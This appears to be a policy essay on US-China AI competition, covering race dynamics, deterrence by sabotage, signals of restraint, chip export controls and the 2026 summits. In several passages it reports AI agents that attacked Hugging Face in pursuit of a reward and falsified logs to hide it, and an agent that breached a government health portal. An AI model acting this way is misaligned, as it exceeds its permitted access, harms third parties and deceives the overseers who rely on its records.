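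The two camps differ most over this feedback. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would give anyone a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish, and hardware, industrial capacity and electricity are likely to limit progress eventually. They also argue that a competitor would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, and think AI programming tools may already be an early stage of this feedback. The evidence cannot yet settle the question, because a tool may speed up coding without speeding up research as a whole.

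The lack of a finish line is a weak reason to reject the term "arms race", because the naval race before 1914 had none either. A better test is whether the United States and China are rapidly building up military AI, each partly in response to the other. Commercial models count only if armed forces use them. Even "technology race" assumes that both states are trying to get somewhere first. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames the story of such a race almost entirely on people and organisations associated with the United States.

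Whether a lead lasts matters for deterrence. If a rival can copy each advance within months, a lead gives it little reason to hold back. If one advance could decide the race, the rival has a great deal to fear and may act before the leader achieves it.

### A prize worth attacking

Katzke and Futerman build their argument on this fear. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumption of those who want to race that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand what is at stake, and ask what a rival would then do. A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own survival. Either might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the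 war limited.

In their view a state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rival might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win.
- It might keep its progress secret, which they think impossible on the necessary scale.
- Its rival might expect to win, but this requires a close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

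Theft creates a further dilemma. If spies can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to attack.

Public statements by advocates of racing can add to this fear. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that statements like this give China and Russia clear grounds for alarm. A leader may intend them to persuade voters at home, but foreign officials can read them too.

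Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) With the payoffs as given here, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival will race.

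That figure depends heavily on the assumption that a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would race once it thought its rival more likely than not to race, and above 10 it would race even against a rival it trusted completely not to. Someone who believes the winner could control superintelligence and keep its advantage will put the value high. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control over its own system, or the end of democracy at home.

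They give another example in which racing looks rational. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, with results it considers equally bad, so it builds. But if racing also brings a 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war before the project is complete, the total risk from building rises to 23.5 per cent, and waiting becomes the better choice. The case for restraint can therefore depend on how likely a preventive attack is.

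Many specialists think a state is unlikely to attack a rival over its AI research. Rendall and colleagues expect most leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack more likely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal what it can and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy work that China hoped to copy.

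There is little evidence from war games. Katzke and Futerman cite one in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. The game shows that players find this logic persuasive once they accept that AI will be decisive, a premise leaders may doubt.

Fearon argues that no lead in AI would let a state safely invade a nuclear power, so a rival has less to fear from losing the race than the racers claim. A superintelligence could not test a disarming nuclear strike in advance, and thousands of things would have to go right the first time. A threatened state could scatter decoys, choose targets and routes at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by much richer enemies.

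Fearon may be right, and a war could still happen. Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent might still strike. Racing also makes Fearon's reassuring view harder to spread, because a government that spends heavily to win supports the belief that winning would be decisive.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

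In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to make the danger of preventive attack a source of stability. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under their proposal, no state would seek dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

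In this argument, the state that is behind in AI deters the leader, which is supposed to hold back, and the lead itself does not deter anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors also worried that, without such a check, fear of losing to a rival could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if the sabotage is likely to be attempted and to succeed. Suppose a state's project has an even chance of success if undisturbed, success is worth 100, and being sabotaged would mean a loss of 60. Racing is worthwhile unless the state puts the chance of successful sabotage above about 45 per cent. If the state also expects to lose 30 by holding back, because its rival might get there first, the threshold rises to about 73 per cent. A state that is confident it can sabotage its rival's project has less to fear from holding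 back, so mutual deterrence works best when both sides expect sabotage to succeed.

Critics doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash for the view that nuclear powers would hesitate to attack each other over AI research. Specialists disagree on whether cyberattacks alone could stop a large programme. Missiles might, but using them would risk the war that the threat is meant to prevent. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks among those who think preventive war most likely and Burdette among those who think it least likely.

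Timing is also a problem. Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to follow progress towards AGI precisely, so a rival might strike too late, or strike a project that was nowhere near success. A clear red line would reduce the confusion, but it would also show the leader how far it could safely go. As Gartzke and Lindsay pointed out, a state that demonstrates a cyber weapon may also lose the use of it.

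Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal in a commentary with Mueller and Iskander Rehman. Mueller borrows its chess comparison, in which a losing state might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If the rival sabotages the leader's AI programme and the leader responds by wrecking the rival's smaller one, the rival still gains from the exchange. This makes the rival's threat more believable, which helps the scheme. But it also gives the rival a reason to strike whenever it is behind, whether or not the leader has bid for dominance, and that could undermine the scheme.

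The leader also has strong reasons to protect its facilities. Mueller lists hardened buildings, concealment, spare capacity and defences against missiles and hackers. These are expensive, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. If they worked, they would remove the threat on which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal relies. The proposal therefore calls for the leader to leave its facilities exposed to reassure its rival, which a government would find very hard to accept if it believed that winning the race would be decisive.

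### The cases against and for racing

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues published the newest full case against racing. They argue that a state that starts a race may lose it, since at most one side can win and leads erode; that it may provoke a war; and that humanity may lose control of an AI far more capable than people are, in which case neither state wins. They cite recent cases of AI systems that broke rules in pursuit of a reward, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If a government's systems escaped in this way, its rival could also mistake the damage for a deliberate attack.

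Their worry about haste agrees with the models in which close races lead states to take risks, and Brundage offers some evidence that competing companies are already rushing. By 2025, leading developers typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He concedes that better testing methods explain part of the change, but he thinks that if they explained all of it, companies would also be fixing more of the known faults before release, and they are not. Commercial competition explains this well enough without any rivalry between states, so a government that stopped racing China would not necessarily slow its companies down.

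Kreps argues for a faster transition to AGI. She thinks states are in greatest danger during the long period before AGI arrives, when each is unsure what the other can do and has reason to assume the worst. A quicker transition would shorten this period, with enough openness for each government to follow the other's progress. AGI could then help by simulating crises, showing leaders how a rival might interpret their actions, and giving both sides similar forecasts.

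Kreps's argument assumes that governments can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Both assumptions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make states more secretive, and Kreps grants that China might prefer secrecy to gain an early advantage. Rendall and colleagues also report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If it is that close, racing would shorten the dangerous period by less. Even if Kreps is right, a fast and open race would keep the peace by letting each side see the other's progress, and being ahead would not help with that.

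Aschenbrenner's case does depend on a lead. He argued that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would neither attack beforehand nor refuse to submit afterwards, and that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. His claim that a lead leaves room for safety is sounder, because in the models of risky races a distant laggard often gives up and lets the leader be careful. But the United States would need a lead that large, and how quickly DeepSeek copied o1 is a reason to doubt that it could keep one.

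The strongest remaining argument for racing is defensive. If superintelligence could overturn the balance of power, and China would pursue it whatever the United States did, then American restraint would let China get there first. The United States would therefore have reason to keep competing rather than depend on a rival's goodwill. This argument would hold even if Beijing drew no conclusion about American resolve.

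### Why restraint is hard to signal

A state that decides to compete may still want to convince its rival that it would not abuse a victory. Patell and Guest study how the United States could do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even with AI that would make doing so easy, and they call such a threat "trampling".

The rival may wait even if it is not certain of its safety. Suppose it would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 in a preventive war. It should attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 30 per cent. That chance combines three estimates: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one aggressively. If the rival puts these at 50, 50 and 60 per cent, the combined chance is 15 per cent and it waits. If American progress raises the first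 two to 90 per cent, the combined chance is 49 per cent and it attacks. To prevent the attack, the United States would have to bring the third estimate down to 37 per cent or less, so a state that advertises its lead makes its rival harder to reassure.

Costly signals work badly here because an aggressive state has more to gain from sending them than a restrained one. In the example of the disputed island, the resolute state would pay more for a signal because it valued being left alone more than the irresolute one did. Suppose that a restrained United States and an aggressive one both want to avoid a war that would cost them 30, and that the aggressive one also expects to gain 100 from dominance. The restrained state will pay at most 30 for a signal that prevents the war, while the aggressive one will pay up to 130. The aggressive state can therefore copy any sunk-cost signal that the restrained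 one is willing to send. Instalment costs fail in the same way if the state must pay them whatever it does.

Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking a promise were larger than the gain from dominance. In the example, a penalty above 100 would make even an aggressive state keep its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that had just become dominant. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) in which audience costs did make assurances credible, but its participants were probably not thinking about a prize of this size.

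The two researchers call this the power shift problem. A cost that matters today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a rival may correctly believe that the current president is restrained but still fear the next one, or fear that power will change the current one. A government cannot fully remove these fears by revealing its present aims.

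### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no new technology, and accept that each would be weak alone.

Diplomats risk little by repeating assurances, so a rival will discount them. Regular contact does help with type shift, because each meeting gives fresh evidence of what the current leaders want. Washington could also appoint officials with a record of caring about other states' sovereignty. But foreigners may not know those records, and an official who was cautious under ordinary conditions might behave differently with overwhelming power.

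Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave. This would be some evidence of their intentions, and public rules for changing the specifications would make a reversal easier to notice. But training does not reliably make a system follow its specification, and someone with access to the model itself can undo that training with few resources.

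Congress could demand more say over the use of force, but some recent proposals would be easy to evade. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat by members of the armed forces that was likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Presidents can also limit notice of covert action to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. Tighter rules would make an attack more politically damaging at home, though a president who expected total victory might attack anyway.

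The Pentagon could open its most secret weapons programmes to more oversight and promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. But a new rule on AI weapons, even if meant to signal restraint, might convince foreign governments that the United States was about to have some, and lead them to race harder or attack sooner.

### Stronger guarantees and what hardware could add

The stronger proposals would change what the United States could do, or what it would lose by breaking a promise. One is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that Washington forfeits if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing large numbers of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control, while American users keep working on them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington attacked anyone. An aggressive state would lose more under this arrangement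 than a restrained one, which is not true of a sunk cost. The arrangement would be convincing only if the chips were worth more to the United States than dominance and it could not retake them by force.

Another proposal is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and rivals would have to know that no ordinary weapons were held in reserve. The sensors would have to resist deception, since the owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapon and an enemy could hide one to keep it locked. A weapon that shuts down inside certain borders would be simpler to check. Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike, though a false alarm could then disable the country's defences. They describe escrow, active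 shields and automatic penalties as speculative, partly because these depend on technologies that do not yet exist.

A state could go further and give up dangerous abilities altogether, for instance by building AI that cannot design new weapons or refuses to. This resembles Kydd's convincing concession, because an aggressive state would lose more by it than a peaceful one. Patell and Guest call it a foreclosure guarantee. To believe the guarantee, a rival would have to confirm that the known systems were safe, that no secret ones existed, and that a harmless system would not help build a harmful successor.

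Chips could make some of this checkable. Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would enforce agreed limits on the hardware that runs AI systems. A rival could then rely on the chip's design instead of a promise or a model's training, and a new president could not reverse the limit with a signature. James Petrie and Onni Aarne, who support the idea, also suggest using such chips to preserve a balance of power, so that no state gains a decisive advantage. That would remove the danger earlier than any promise about how a state would use that advantage.

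The technology may take several more years to develop, and limits on chips would leave some gaps. A system barred from designing weapons could still make discoveries in chemistry or materials that weapons designers would use. A rival would also need a way to check that there was no hidden data centre full of ordinary chips. China would have to be sure, too, that the United States, whose companies design the leading AI chips, had left no way round the limit.

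## How the United States and China have reacted to each other's AI efforts

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Its goals were for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials had started work on the plan before the Ke Jie match, but two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's March 2016 victory over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol had deeply impressed Chinese politicians.

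Google's program showed a lead, and Chinese leaders noticed. In its plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and tied it to national security. The visible lead drew China into competing harder, but Google was not trying to deter anyone, so the case provides little evidence about deliberate signals.

Some American commentators in turn misread the Chinese plan. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030, but these commentators mistook the figure for planned government spending. CSET researchers later estimated China's public spending on AI research in 2018 at about $2 billion to $8 billion. In 2021 a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned Congress that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and called for much higher spending.

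### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines and expertise needed to make them. The department gave military reasons, including China's use of supercomputers to design weapons. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

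US export controls limit what China can build, whatever its leaders believe about American strength. A Chinese company that trains a smaller model because it cannot buy enough chips has been held back, but not persuaded to stop trying. Any deterrent effect would have had to come from what Beijing inferred from the controls.

Beijing saw the American export controls as hostile. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. His government complained to the World Trade Organization, barred the American chipmaker Micron from important infrastructure projects, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. China already wanted its own chip industry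 before the controls, having launched the first two funds in 2014 and 2019, but the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the American deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". Replicator has the clearest claim to be a deterrent of any programme in this record. In the deterrence formula, Hicks was trying to lower q, China's chance of a successful attack on Taiwan, and raise C, the cost of the attack.

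The Pentagon put about $500 million into Replicator in 2024, less than 0.1 per cent of the American defence budget, and asked for a similar amount for 2025. It named a few of the weapons, such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that explodes on its target, and kept others secret. By the deadline of August 2025 it had fielded hundreds of systems rather than the thousands it had promised, according to press reports, and had moved the work to a new group. Chinese planners could therefore see that the Pentagon had missed a target it had set publicly.

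China has not attacked Taiwan since Hicks spoke, but it had not attacked in the decades before either. Its forces held large exercises around the island in May and October 2024 and in April and December 2025. Xi had other reasons for caution, including the difficulty of landing an army by sea, the American submarines already in the Pacific, the damage to trade, and his removal of many senior commanders. Nobody has produced a Chinese document linking a decision about Taiwan to Replicator. The drones may still have made Chinese planners a little less confident, but outsiders could not see that.

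### DeepSeek and the American response

DeepSeek surprised American officials in turn on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had made for China to comply with the 2022 export limits. Washington had extended the limits to cover the H800 in October 2023. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

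Americans disagreed about what DeepSeek's success meant for export controls, but neither side wanted the United States to compete less. Some concluded that the controls had failed, or had taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that claims that DeepSeek threatened American leadership were greatly overstated, but that its success made the controls "even more existentially important" than before. His view has some support from a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was.

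US chip policy did not follow either argument consistently, and by the end of 2025 it was looser than speeches about winning had suggested. In April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip made to comply with the tighter rules. It let sales resume in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

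### Two plans in the summer of 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Officials proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, closer tracking of exported chips and the sale of complete American AI systems to allies. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

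In August the State Council issued detailed guidelines for its AI Plus programme, which aims to use AI throughout the economy and government. The guidelines set adoption targets of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030 for new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). They set no date for overtaking the United States in the most capable models. The programme was not a reply to Trump's plan, since Li had introduced the phrase "AI Plus" in March 2024.

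China's AI Plus programme is the main evidence that its AI goals differ from America's. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the researcher Kyle Chan describes Chinese national programmes, including the 2017 plan, as aimed at using AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. He gave the same account to the House committee on competition with China. If he is right, there is less for an American lead in frontier (most capable) models to deter, because Beijing's main goals do not require it to be first.

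The difference is one of emphasis. Chan himself reports that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack as well as defence. Some Chinese companies also aim to build frontier AI. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and Chan reports that the company planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

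Chan also writes that Chinese laboratories, especially young companies, lack computing power because of the chip controls and limited capital. China's focus on adoption may therefore come partly from necessity. It probably doesn't show that the American lead deterred Chinese leaders from competing at the frontier, because the State Council was already promoting AI throughout the economy in 2017, in the same plan that promised China would lead the world by 2030.

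### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the American armed forces. He called military AI a race, asked the services to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, and set up "pace-setting" projects. One of these, on deterrence, was meant to replace fixed deployments with pressure that commanders could adjust and whose results they could measure.

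The most widely used military AI at that point was more modest. In December 2025 the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a website that offered commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff. A Chinese planner could infer from this that American officers would soon write reports faster, but could infer little about who would win a battle in the Taiwan Strait. The strategy itself was better evidence, though it mainly showed that the United States was in a hurry.

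In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the People's Liberation Army has also sought to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries can. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's advice. Each army can point to the other's programme as a reason to hurry, but both would want to decide faster against any enemy.

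### Distillation and the gap in chips

During 2026 the American complaint shifted from what China built to how China built it. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek as early as January 2025 of distilling its models, which means training another model on their answers. Anthropic made the same accusation against three Chinese companies in February 2026. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published that May, argued that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and that their task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

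According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories stayed close to American ones by obtaining American computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and by systematically distilling American models. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it sells such models and competes with the laboratories it accuses.

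If the accusation is true, Chinese companies saw the American lead, judged that matching it directly would take too many chips, and used distillation to follow with fewer. A laggard behaves this way when it can copy and has no reason to stop competing. Distillation can make leads even shorter than Huntington expected, because the follower can learn from the leader's own system.

The US lead in AI chips, by contrast, appears to be growing. Anthropic cited an analysis that put the combined computing power of the chips made by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Other Chinese companies also make chips, so the national gap is probably smaller than the gap between the two companies.

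### Three summits and an incident channel

While American companies complained about copying, the two governments returned to talking about AI. Their officials had held an earlier round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he calls China and the United States the "two leading AI powers" and says they need to work together on both development and governance. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the two sides were looking for "a realistic and manageable pathway for long-term dialogue".

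Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' published accounts of the May meeting and found that both used "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She wrote that Washington came away advertising deals, while Beijing "came away advertising a doctrine". Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

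The AI talks that the two countries agreed to in May began in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, carries the announcement from China's Commerce Ministry, which gives no details of the discussions. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

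At the Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese government promised it "in November". The White House statement also uses Trump's term "SI". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House claimed that Xi had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

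The need for a channel had become obvious over the summer. VOA reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if such agents reached sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

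Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff to do it. Chan expected them to concentrate on cases of serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Such a channel would help with the problem Acemoglu and Wolitzky described, in which a state does not know that its rival has misread it.

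### What happened in November

American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the first session of a working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

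On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

In an hour-long meeting with Trump, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and asked that AI always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says he is not surprised that the Chinese account of the meeting left out chips. "Strategic competition between China and the US cannot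 be easily changed," he says, and the task is to keep domestic politics from taking over the relationship.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what they would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent was more specific the same day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described an understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

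VOA found that neither government put this understanding into a written statement. The Czech site Volný asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 on a narrower rule, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is easier to evade, because an army could let software choose its targets and still have an officer give the order to begin.

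The AI exchange promised for November seems to have consisted mainly of the presidents' conversation, since neither The Straits Times nor KJZZ reported a separate round of talks between officials. The scope of the incident channel was still unclear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the test of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements.

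### How large a lead is enough?

Some Americans want to slow the development of the most powerful models but disagree about how China would respond. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that if democracies slowed by more than the American lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", to give democracies room to slow down.

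In December Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, wrote in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* that nobody could say how large a US lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, several people had told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough.

Qian treats the American lead in AI as settled. She cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models and shows Chinese systems consistently trailing by months. Americans remain anxious despite these results because people switch to other measures on which China seems stronger. She examines several of these, including talent, electricity and data.

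Prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, so laboratories in both countries train mostly on the same Western material.

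According to Qian, Americans often mistake Chinese policy documents for descriptions of what China can already do. The misreading of the 2017 plan is a good example. She concludes that the worry is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

The record since 2022 gives her view some support. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, and Amodei did so again four years later, after the United States had tightened its chip controls several times. In November 2026, while defending new restrictions, Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips.

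Those who favour a wider lead can reply that the advantage in chips may be large, but a slowdown would affect models, where Chan puts the advantage at "several months or more". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that of the factors in the gap that the United States can control, access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant. On this view, the chip lead has to keep growing because smuggling, rented computing and distillation keep eroding the lead in models.

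If American laboratories were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after 16 months. Officials who feared that the true lead was only four months would plan for it to disappear in eight. But if Chinese laboratories depend partly on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. If their speed fell to three-quarters, the eight-month lead would last 32 months. These figures are invented, but if Anthropic is right that distillation keeps Chinese laboratories close, some of this effect is real, and pacing is less risky than Amodei's rule suggests.

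According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI cooperation. A wider American lead might therefore make Beijing more willing to bargain. Chan thinks the lead has already helped on the American side. He told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks.

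Chan's explanation only partly conflicts with Qian's. A president may feel secure enough to talk but not to slow down, and Trump agreed to guardrails but not to any limit on speed. The commitments with deadlines that his officials had obtained by early December came from American companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six of them agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later.

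### Was either side deterred?

The few cases of Chinese restraint have better explanations than deterrence. Bessent reported that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips although they could buy them under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. If he is right, buying few H200s was a way of competing harder. Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, but Chan traces this to a shortage of chips and money. Xi has called for human control of AI, but he gave up little by doing so and set no limit on Chinese models or weapons.

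China came closest to deterring the United States by restricting mineral exports. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, the metals used in the magnets inside motors, missiles and cars. China refines most of the world's supply, and American factories soon ran short. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip to China to resume in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the sales in a trade deal on magnets.

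The pattern repeated that autumn. In September the Commerce Department extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms already on its restricted lists. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and each government then suspended its new measure for a year.

American officials saw this threat, understood it and stepped back. China's leverage came from an industrial lead, but it worked because Beijing could withhold something that American factories needed within weeks. A lead in AI models gives neither government a comparable hold over the other. The episode was also partly a bargain, since China gave something up too. Trump had other reasons to sell chips, including the revenue, pressure from Nvidia, and his belief, repeated in November 2026, that China would otherwise "make them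 themselves".

Even this restraint had limits. When reporters asked Trump on 16 November about divisions in his administration over China, he replied that he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics. His Commerce Department issued the new chip rule the same day. By then Republicans had lost ground in the midterm elections, and a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, so the administration had domestic reasons to look firm. China still controlled its rare earths, and when the September summit ended, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to levels it considered appropriate.

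## What the races cost allies and third countries

In 2025 China used its rare earth controls as leverage against Washington in response to American tariffs, but it required licences for sales to every country. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan that May for lack of parts, and European suppliers shut production lines, although Japan and the European Union had no part in imposing the tariffs.

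A race between great powers can harm other countries. One rival may press them to take its side, and the other may then cut its trade with them. They may become targets in a war or suffer from an accident. Their factories may pay more for parts and materials. If a neighbour gets new weapons from one of the rivals, these countries may have to arm too. They can also gain protection, investment and a stronger bargaining position.

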